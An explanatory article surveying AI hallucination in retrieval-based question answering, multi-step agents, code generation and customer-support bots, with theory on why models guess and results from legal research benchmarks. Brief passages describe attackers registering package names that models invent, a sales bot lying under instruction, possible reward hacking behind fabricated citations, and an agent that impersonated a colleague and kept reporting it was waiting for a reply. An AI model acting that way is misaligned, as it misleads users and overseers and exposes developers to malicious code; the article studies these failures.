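# AI Hallucination by Product Type and Its Effects on User Trust

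## What hallucination is and what makes a product exposed to it

A hallucination is output that an AI model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the sources or situation it is working from. The term mostly applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large collections of text and produce new text a fragment at a time. A hallucinated sentence usually reads like a correct one. Companies now build these models into search tools, coding assistants, customer-service desks and agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The product built around a model strongly affects how often false output appears, who notices it and what harm it does.

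The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over the years. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then used it for any statement the source document did not support, even a true one. As models grew more capable, it came to cover factual errors as well.

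### Two kinds of hallucination and their neighbours

Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still divide hallucinations into two types, usually called factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. Factuality hallucinations contradict the facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the material the model was given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the original article says the regulator approved it in 2019.

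An output can be true but unfaithful to its source. Suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues point out that a researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination, while one who works on general-knowledge questions might not. They propose that every test state its reference world (what counts as true), the part of that world the model can see, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. Each claim in the output can then be labeled true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Unknown claims do not automatically count, but many tests include them, which can change a published hallucination rate considerably.

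A model can also give a wrong answer by accurately repeating an outdated source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model whose training text ends in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo instead of Paris. The paper does not call this a hallucination, because the answer is consistent with the training text. A test that checks answers against current facts will still mark it wrong, and the user is misinformed either way, but fixing this kind of error requires someone to update the source.

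In a reasoning mistake, the model draws a wrong conclusion from correct facts. For example, it might correctly read a fare of $400 and a discount of 25 percent, then give the price as $320 instead of $300. The line between reasoning mistakes and hallucinations is not clear. Cossio lists faulty arithmetic as a hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues include a model's miscount of the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" because the answer contradicts the user's prompt.

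*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as stating what one believes to be false, with the intent that someone else believe it. Whether a model has beliefs is contentious, so the paper substitutes the answer the model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to deceive. By this standard, a sales bot would be lying if it gave the correct battery life in response to a neutral question but a longer one when instructed to close the deal. Ordinary users rarely have the access needed to run this test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, states that honesty has no working definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

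A confident guess is a harder case that falls in between. Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for a wrong picture of the world, and they exclude cases where training has rewarded a model for sounding sure when it is not. Kalai and colleagues argue that this reward is a main reason hallucinations persist. The definition above has to include confident guesses because it is based on the output, and someone reading a wrong birthday cannot see which process produced it.

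### The four products

Products that answer questions from retrieved sources use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component fetches passages from a collection of documents, and the model writes its answer from them, often with citations. A hallucination here is typically a false claim with a source attached. The source may not exist (a fabricated citation), or it may be a real document that does not support the claim (an unsupported citation). *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested such systems on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One question was how the law requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry. The law has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did.

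An AI agent pursues a task over several steps, choosing actions and using tools. At each step the model receives its instructions, the history of what it has done and an observation of its surroundings, such as the contents of a web page, and it picks the next action. Hallucination takes the form of a plan that assumes a state of affairs that does not hold. In a case that Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, describe, an agent had to message several people about their passwords. It wrote to Mike Chen and then tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson. The switch failed, and the screen still showed Mike's chat. The agent carried on as if it had succeeded and sent Mark's password to Mike. (An agent that reads the screen correctly and still picks a poor action has made a mistake, but not a hallucinated one.)

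Code generation turns a request in ordinary language into a program. Programs rely on packages, which are ready-made software that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model can call for a package that does not exist, an error called package hallucination. Often the installation fails, but anyone with an email address can register a package, and neither registry reviews first uploads (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). An attacker can query a model, collect the package names it invents, and register malicious packages under them. A developer who then gets one of these names from a model and installs the package runs the attacker's code.

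A customer support bot answers in a company's name, usually from its help pages and policies and sometimes with access to the customer's account. It may use retrieval, like the first product, but it appears to speak with the company's authority. Its characteristic hallucination is an invented policy. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant, found that switching between computers logged them out. One wrote to support and got an email from "Sam" saying that a subscription covered one device for security reasons. eWeek reported that Sam was a bot and the rule did not exist. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* entry records reports that customers cancelled their subscriptions over it.

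### From error to harm

A hallucination that nobody acts on wastes little more than the time it takes to discard it. It causes harm only if it gets past every check and someone then acts on it.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows the whole chain from a chatbot's error to a customer's loss. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The airline's website chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which Air Canada does not allow. Moffatt could have checked this, because the chatbot's message included a link to the correct policy, and the airline relied on that link in its defence, according to Out-Law News. Moffatt still bought the tickets, and the tribunal later awarded $650.88 in damages, CTV News reported. The conversation took place in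 the month ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may well have been older, scripted software, but the chain is the same either way.

Put as arithmetic, the chain reads:

expected harm per answer = error rate × share of errors missed and acted on × cost of an error once acted on

The first two factors together make up a product's exposure, which is how likely it is to produce a hallucination that people miss and then act on. The third is severity. A low error rate does not guarantee low exposure. Suppose one product errs in 10 percent of its answers and users act on a tenth of those errors, while another errs in 2 percent and users act on four-fifths. The second product makes a fifth as many errors but has the higher exposure, at 1.6 percent of answers against 1 percent. These figures don't account for how much harm each error does.

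The cost in this formula has to be the average over only the errors that people act on, which can differ widely from the average over all errors. If users catch the absurd mistakes but miss the subtle ones, and the subtle ones are more harmful, then averaging over every error on a test will understate the harm.

### Why published rates do not compare

Most published tests measure only the error rate, but in different units, which may be a single claim, a whole answer, a package name or a task.

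The error rate per answer can be much higher than the error rate per claim. In a hypothetical answer with 18 claims, each claim has a 1.5 percent chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that all 18 are right is 0.985^18, or about 76 percent, so the answer has about a 24 percent chance of containing at least one false claim. With only five claims of the same quality, that chance drops to about 7 percent, even though the model is no more accurate.

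Das and colleagues report a real system close to this one. It combined a keyword search with GPT-5 and answered 149 questions about the GDPR, making an average of 17.9 claims per answer. They counted 1.5 percent of the claims as hallucinated and found at least one hallucination in 20.1 percent of answers. That is a little under the figure from the invented example, apparently because real errors cluster. Of the 30 affected answers, 15 contained two or more bad claims. Assuming that errors are independent simplifies the arithmetic, but it isn't a safe way to predict a product's record.

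The 20.1 percent figure includes claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. It falls to 10.7 percent if only contradicted claims are counted. I would not rely on the exact difference, though.

On civil law questions, the same system has a strict rate of 16.6 percent and a broad rate of 8.3 percent, which is impossible if both counts are based on the same labels.

Changing the unit of measurement can reverse a ranking. Churilov ran five models on nearly 40,000 programming prompts each. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, had the highest hallucination rate per package name, with 5.02 percent of the packages it mentioned not existing, but the lowest rate per response, at 2.15 percent. This is mainly because the model declined or returned no usable code on 31.5 percent of prompts. A refusal counts as a response but mentions no packages, so it lowers the per-response rate without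 changing the per-package rate.

An agent's measured hallucination rate also depends on which situations are tested. Zhang and colleagues freeze an agent just before a point where it is likely to go wrong and judge its next action. This is a sensible way to study failures, but the resulting rate applies only to the risky moments they selected. To convert it into a rate per task, we would need to know how often such moments arise in ordinary use and whether the agent recovers afterwards.

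### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

The share of errors that people miss and act on depends partly on how much they trust the system. Trust is a user's belief that the system's output is dependable. Reliance is whether the user accepts, checks or rejects that output. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability.

The standard account of calibrated trust comes from *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See's review of research on autopilots, ship navigation and industrial control. They credit earlier work by Muir and by Lee and Moray. They define trust as an attitude that grows out of beliefs, and reliance as a behaviour. When trust exceeds what a system can do, they call it overtrust. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours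 before it ran aground. When trust falls short of what a system can do, they call it distrust, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) applies the same scheme to language models but calls the second failure "undertrust".

Trust affects how much people rely on a system, but Lee and See note that workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill do too. A lawyer who doubts an AI answer may still paste it into a filing an hour before the deadline, and a colleague who trusts the same tool may check every citation because the court requires it. An experiment that asks people how much they trust a system therefore doesn't measure how many errors they would let through.

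Trust also needs to distinguish reliable answers from unreliable ones, not just be right on average. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who knows that a research tool gets one answer in five wrong, and trusts every answer to the same moderate degree, is about right on average but doesn't know which answers to check.

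## Why the four kinds of product should differ, in theory

Kalai and colleagues set out the best-known theoretical account of hallucination in September 2025. It concerns language models in general rather than products, but it identifies conditions that make errors likely, and each of the four kinds of product changes those conditions differently. The argument follows the two stages of training. In pretraining, a developer fits a model to a huge body of text, which produces a "base model". In post-training, the developer adjusts the base model to be helpful and accurate, partly by rewarding good answers.

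### Generating is at least as hard as judging

A model that generated only valid statements could also be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, because it would assign no probability to invalid ones. A model that classifies statements badly must therefore also generate invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues express this relationship as an inequality.

They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid, in proportion to how often they occur in the text the model learns from, and half are random errors. The model's own probabilities serve as the judge. A statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and m the share of test statements that this judge gets wrong. Then

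rate of false output ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

A base model's error rate is at least twice the rate at which it misjudges statements, minus two corrections. The first, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the correction is about half a percent. The second, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements that pass and the share of the source text they make up.

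The factor of two comes from the design of the test. A false statement that passes adds at least 1/|E| to the model's rate of false output, but only half of 1/|E| to the judge's error rate, because false statements make up only half the test. The judge can also fail a valid statement. Suppose the valid statements that fail make up 30 percent of the source text. A calibrated model then puts about 30 percent of its probability on statements below the threshold. Very little of that probability can be on valid statements, so most of it is on false ones.

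The proof assumes a finite set of plausible statements and source text with no errors in it. Errors in the text would only make the model's output less accurate. The bound is informative only if δ is small, which is plausible for base models because, if δ were large, scaling some probabilities up or down would fit the text better. A small δ is less plausible after post-training, and Kalai and colleagues call hallucination inevitable only for base models. A system that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

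### Facts that appear once

Judging is hardest where there is no pattern to learn. Spelling follows rules, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive that a base model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

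Facts that appear only once in the training data matter because they indicate how much the model has not seen. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species recorded only once, then roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of new species. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated base model still answers questions about facts it has not seen, and it gets nearly all of them wrong.

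The full bound also subtracts 2/|E|, δ and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the last term is about 12 percentage points, which lowers the floor in the birthday example to about 8 percent. With a billion examples, the term is half a point.

This explanation does not account well for fabricated citations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, notes that researchers publicise their work, so a paper's title tends to appear many times, on web pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists. Few references should therefore appear only once, yet models are notorious for inventing them. The paper suggests that neural networks are worse than databases at storing exact titles. That may be right, but it is a separate explanation, and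 the floor gives no estimate of how often a model will invent a reference.

### Why post-training leaves the guesses in place

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models encourage guessing instead. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing has a higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a 10 percent chance, for example, a guess scores 0.1 points on average and abstaining scores zero. Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine give no credit for abstaining, and the tenth may score it below an answer that contains hallucinations.

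The 2026 paper shows the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. Kalai and colleagues also had models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28 to 9 percent, but right answers also fell, from 71 to 61 percent. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject the fix. The researchers propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself.

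Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole diagnosis. They argue that a transformer, the design behind current language models, must always produce a continuation and has no internal sign of what it does not know. On their view, rewards can change the style of the guesses, but only a checker outside the model can stop them. But "I don't know" is also a continuation, and the SimpleQA figures suggest that models do have some sign of their own ignorance. When instructed to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini left 1.5 percent of questions unanswered instead of 63.2 percent, but its accuracy rose only from 16.0 to 21.8 percent. It was right on roughly 9 percent of the extra questions it answered, compared with 43 percent of those it answered without the instruction, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

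Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that any model, calibrated or not, hallucinates with high probability if it assigns probability to statements outside its training data, and that more data alone does not prevent this. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic or code, where a model that has learned the rules can write correct things that nobody has written before.

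Other objections concern the remedy. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but objects that they would harm the user's experience. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering even when the prompt stated the penalty for errors and told them to use their confidence to avoid it. Kalai and colleagues did find that models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at the higher penalties, all four of their main test models would have scored better by declining every question.

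It is still unclear whether rewards cause models to fabricate citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested preregistered predictions by putting 900 questions to open models at successive stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8 percent in base models to 56.7 percent after post-training, and asking for citations raised it sharply only in the post-trained models. Based on the incentive account, Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be concentrated where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it was not. Naboulsi's answer is "possibly, but not proven", because a model that merely follows the instruction to supply citations would behave in much the same way. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

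### Retrieval moves errors to the search and the reading

A model that writes from a document does not have to remember the fact, so the floor on errors from facts seen only once in training should no longer apply. An obscure regulation only has to be in the collection that the product searches. The product can still fail in two other ways, which *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* (2026) calls retrieval failure and generation failure. In retrieval failure, the search misses the right passage or returns irrelevant ones. In generation failure, the search returns the right passage among irrelevant text, and the model answers incorrectly. If the search finds the right passage 95 percent of the time and the model then reads it correctly 97 percent of the time, about 92 percent of answers are grounded, and most of the failures begin with the search. Fabricated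 citations should become rare, because the product can point to documents it holds, but unsupported citations should persist.

Retrieval does not fully replace recall, however. The model keeps what it learned in training, and Liu and colleagues note that it may fail to resolve conflicts between that knowledge and the retrieved passage. Ordinary scoring also still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful, so *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) penalizes wrong answers when scoring retrieval products. *SoK* (2026), a review of systems in which an agent runs the search, describes an in-between case where the passages are on topic but do not contain the answer. This may be the hardest case for a user to spot, since the citation looks relevant.

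The source may also be wrong. The survey *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) warns that outdated or misleading passages carry through to the answer and create a false sense of factuality. An answer that repeats a repealed rule will pass any test that only compares it with its source.

### Long plans multiply small error rates

If a plan has N independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability p^N. At 99 percent per step, a 100-step plan succeeds about 37 percent of the time, and the chance of success falls below half at 69 steps. At 99.9 percent per step, a 100-step plan succeeds about 90 percent of the time, and the chance of success doesn't fall below half until 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that small gains per step therefore allow much longer tasks. *Is there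 a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to whole tasks and gives each agent a half-life, measured by how long a human would need for the task.

Ord dropped the constant-risk model in 2026, concluding that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success curves behind this conclusion cannot establish it, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can make success fall more slowly than the model predicts even if the risk within each task is constant. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time in half of all tasks and 95 percent of the time in the other half, ten-step tasks succeed 79 percent of the time on average. Compounding that average would give 10 percent at a hundred steps, but the true figure is 46 percent, because nearly all the hard tasks fail and nearly all the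 easy ones succeed.

Zhao also tested whether a step stays equally hard in a longer task. When two open models were asked for twice as many steps, they were less accurate on the opening steps that both versions shared. This happened in all four experiments, and it would push success below p^N. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found such a shortfall in some models. A step error rate that rises with the length of the task can explain it. The paper instead attributed it to errors that persist from one step to the next, and Sinha and colleagues found that models err more when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. But if one error is enough to fail the task, persistence alone cannot explain the shortfall, because concentrating the same number of errors in fewer runs leaves more runs without any.

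If an agent notices and fixes half its mistakes, an error rate of 1 percent per step effectively falls to 0.5 percent, and its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37 to 61 percent. Agents seem to manage this mainly when they receive an error signal. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but overlooked details when there was no such signal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

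Wang and colleagues used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs. In 72 percent of them, evidence against the mistake was already in the record before the failure, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents fix a mistake and then succeed. Still, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also attributes failure on long tasks less to frequent errors than to agents not noticing their first one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats the assumption that errors compound independently as a useful null model, not a confirmed law, so the 37 percent is not a forecast for any real agent. The prediction is that failures become more common as tasks get longer, and that mistakes which trigger no error message cause most of the harm.

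### Code comes with cheap checks

The theorem links false output to a model's inability to tell valid output from invalid. Code can be checked outside the model, much like the external checking that Ackermann and Emanuilov call for. A computer can often run a program in seconds, and a query to a registry shows whether a package name exists. If such checks catch 80 percent of errors and a model errs in 10 percent of its programs, only 2 percent of its programs reach the user with errors.

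Citations are harder to check than code because, as Naboulsi points out, deciding whether a reference exists means searching the published literature, which no self-contained test can do. At equal error rates, exposure should therefore be lower for code than for answers with citations. A coding agent that runs its own programs also gets explicit error messages, which agents tend to recover from.

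The checks miss some errors. A program that applies a discount twice still runs, and a test will catch the mistake only if someone wrote the right test. Naboulsi cites an audit by Zhong and colleagues that found 16 percent of 1,968 benchmark tasks exploitable, so even passing an established test is imperfect evidence that a program works correctly. Looking up a package name fails in the most dangerous case, when an attacker has registered an invented name, because the package then exists. The errors that survive may therefore be more harmful on average than the ones the checks remove.

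### Customers cannot see the policy

A support bot could well have the lowest error rate of the four products. Customers ask the same questions again and again about a limited set of policies, which is close to the fixed list of questions in Kalai and colleagues' example of a system that never hallucinates. (Facts about one customer's account are different. No training text contains them, so the bot has to look them up.)

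The prediction is about the share of errors that people miss and act on. A developer can test code by running it, but a customer usually can't see the company's policy database and was already checking the policy by asking the company. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, adds that users may assume AI output works like a traditional information source. Customers could therefore miss and act on a large share of a bot's errors, even if it rarely makes them.

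Customers can check some answers, since many policies are public. Air Canada's chatbot even linked to the page that contradicted it, yet Moffatt bought the tickets. That case supports the prediction, but it suggests that people don't check because they see little point when the answer already comes from the company, rather than because they can't. Customers can also recognize some false answers without looking anything up, as when a bot reports that a parcel is still in transit after it has arrived. And the company has access to its own database, so it could check answers before sending them.

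### What would count against each prediction

The prediction about retrieval fails if models given the right passage make as many false claims as models working from memory. It also fails if products with a working search err mostly by citing documents that do not exist, rather than by misreporting real ones.

The compounding explanation is wrong for agents if they succeed just as often when the same task is made longer, or if they correct most of the mistakes that trigger no error message. Comparing success rates across different tasks cannot test the explanation, for the reason Zhao gives.

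For code, the prediction concerns the errors that remain after checking, so a high rate of invented packages or broken programs would not count against it. The prediction would lose support if running programs and looking up names removed only a small share of errors, or if developers accepted incorrect code as often as readers accept false claims with citations.

The prediction about customer support is wrong if customers question a large share of false answers before acting on them. A low error rate would not refute it. A lack of complaints would not confirm it either, because a customer who never learns that a refund was due has no reason to complain.

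## Tests of question answering with retrieved sources

If the prediction about retrieval is right, products that search a document collection will seldom invent sources but will still cite real sources that do not support their claims. Legal research tools are a fair test of this because their makers marketed them as a solution to hallucination. LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate American legal research, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at the other, Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

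### Commercial legal tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims in spring 2024. They wrote a list of 202 questions, ranging from bar exam problems to queries about overruled cases, and registered it in advance so that they could not pick questions the tools were bound to fail. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17 percent of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on 33 percent.

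The near-tie at 17 percent between Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI is misleading. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guidance articles by the company's own lawyers, either declined to answer or gave a correct answer without a citation on 62 percent of the questions. Lexis+ AI did so on 18 percent. Among the remaining answers, about a fifth from Lexis+ AI contained a hallucination, compared with more than two-fifths from each of the other two tools.

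The citations mostly led to real documents. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case that a different judge had decided. LexisNexis's slogan was true here only in that the link worked. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors are more dangerous than invented cases because a lawyer must read and understand the case to notice them. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often lawyers miss either kind of error. Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing it. The researchers suspect that a filter removed citations to overruled cases but left the sentences in place, which would leave the least reliable claims without a source to check.

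These figures are out of date. LexisNexis had released a second version of its tool before the paper's June 2024 revision. The questions were also deliberately hard, so the rates do not estimate how often a lawyer would have encountered a hallucination in ordinary work.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer tools from the same companies on a different task, the statutory survey, which compares what each state's law says on one point. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Its answer key comes from a compilation that takes attorneys at the US Department of Labor more than six months to produce. Westlaw AI answered 58 percent of the questions correctly and Lexis+ AI 64 percent. Judging from the reported error counts, "yes" was the correct answer to about 40 to 45 percent of the questions, so a program that always answered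 "no" would have done about as well as Westlaw AI.

Westlaw AI found 91 percent of the provisions in the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. For example, it reported that Alaska could deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments, citing real provisions that covered other matters, including child support. Lexis+ AI found only 29 percent of the provisions, and 69 percent of its "yes" answers were right. It typically erred by leaving a state off the list. Such an omission will mislead a lawyer who assumes the list is complete, though it is not clearly a hallucination.

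The answer key had errors too. Afane and colleagues also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build, and it scored 83 percent. They then checked its 181 apparent false positives against the statutes and found that 135 were real provisions that the government's attorneys had missed. Correcting for these raised STARA's score to 92 percent. The researchers did not fully rescore the commercial tools. The same correction would probably raise Westlaw AI's score, because it nearly always answers yes, but it could lower Lexis+ AI's score, because that tool would have missed many of the added provisions.

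How the researchers had to query the tools also affected the results. Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters per query, so they had to cut most of the background from their questions. Lexis+ AI changed 12 of 24 answers when they asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66 to 83 percent. The two studies tested different products on different tasks, so their results don't show whether legal tools improved after 2024.

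### From claims to answers

Das and colleagues built their own systems, which let them change one part at a time. They combined two search methods with four models and asked all eight systems 317 questions, 149 about the GDPR in English and 168 about Luxembourg's civil code in French. The share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim ranged from 8.3 to 48.3 percent. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the worst results on both bodies of law.

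The system with keyword search and GPT-5 hallucinated in 1.5 percent of its claims, and 20.1 percent of its GDPR answers contained a hallucination. A weaker system, which paired the older open model Mixtral with a search that matches meaning instead of keywords, hallucinated in 4.7 percent of its claims, about three times the rate. But it made only a third as many claims per answer, so a similar share of its answers, 21.5 percent, contained a hallucination. A reader who uses a single sentence from an answer is therefore much safer with GPT-5, but one who relies on the whole answer runs about the same risk with either system.

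The strict count, which includes only contradicted claims, can change which design looks better. When the researchers switched GPT-5 from keyword search to search by meaning, the share of GDPR answers with any hallucinated claim rose from 20.1 to 36.2 percent, but the share with a contradicted claim fell from 10.7 to 5.3 percent. An unsupported claim may still be true, since the model could have remembered it from training. The broad count is therefore more useful to a lawyer who must cite authority for every statement, and the strict count to a reader who mainly wants to avoid false information. But Das and colleagues list expert review of the labels as future work, and their civil-law figures have the inconsistency described earlier, with strict rates above broad ones.

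Questions with false premises, such as the one about a GDPR registry that does not exist, require a system to reject part of the question. The main set has only 13 of them, and the keyword-search GPT-5 system answered all 13 without hallucinating. A legal expert then wrote 142 new questions, including 26 with false premises about the GDPR. The same system hallucinated on eight of those 26 (30.8 percent), compared with 15.6 percent of general GDPR questions. All six systems that answered the new set did worse on false premises about the GDPR, and four of the six did worse on false premises about civil law, but the samples are small.

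Magesh and colleagues found the opposite, with the tools scoring higher accuracy on their 22 false-premise questions than on any other category. Part of the difference comes from the grading, because on these questions alone they gave credit for a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources. But Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool also often corrected the false premise outright. How obviously false a premise is may matter as much as whether it is false, but neither study varied that.

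The hallucination rate also depends on who writes the test. The GPT-5 system with keyword search hallucinated in 8.3 percent of its civil-law answers on the main set and 33.8 percent on the expert's new set. Das and colleagues conclude that ordinary citizens' questions are harder than legal experts' questions, which would be worrying because citizens are less able to spot an error, but the results differed by model. On civil law, Llama with keyword search had a rate of 80 percent for citizens' questions and 26 percent for experts'. GPT-5 with the same search did better on citizens' questions, with a rate of 3 percent compared with 12 percent for experts'.

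### Where retrieval breaks down

Commercial legal tools show the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare those documents with the answers and work out likely causes for each hallucination. The table shows the percentage of each tool's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. The columns do not add up to 100 percent because one hallucination can have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
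|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The answer used a source that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model made an error of fact or reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Searches often miss the right document because they match wording when the question calls for legal analysis. One question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depended on negligence law, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The tool apparently searched without first identifying the legal issue, which a lawyer would have done. Search problems were the most common cause of failures for Lexis+ AI but not for Westlaw's tool, which often retrieved relevant documents and drew the wrong conclusion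 from them.

A search can also return documents that are on topic but lack the information needed to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, a study from Google and two universities, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish this problem from models misreading the documents. They call the retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is correct. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition with 93 percent accuracy on 115 human-labelled examples, so the researchers used it to sort about 1,450 questions from three public tests.

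Documents made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 percent of questions without documents and 52 percent with them, while GPT-4o's rate fell only from 34.4 to 31.2 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 to 18.6 percent, although it probably declined every question without documents partly because of the prompt, not only because it lacked the answers. The drop in abstention is partly intended, since documents let models answer more questions, but the models also often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when the text was insufficient.

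Telling a model to decline whenever the text is insufficient would lose many correct answers. The leading models answered 35 to 62 percent of those questions correctly, by drawing on memory, filling a gap in the text or guessing between two options. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple statistical model to predict hallucinations from the sufficiency label and the language model's own confidence. The product then declines when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold chosen by its operator. Among the answers given, this raised the share that were correct by 2 to 10 percent for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, a smaller Google model. Training models on examples of "I don't know" worked less well, and those models still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

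Models also misread documents that contain the answer. Even with sufficient text, the models in this study generally gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. In some cases the model failed to combine facts from several passages or to do the arithmetic. In others the document disagreed with the test's answer key, so the model may have read it correctly and still been marked wrong. Among the legal tools, Westlaw's misread a source when it reported that a court had recognised users' property rights in the online game Second Life. The cited passage described an announcement by the company that a user was suing.

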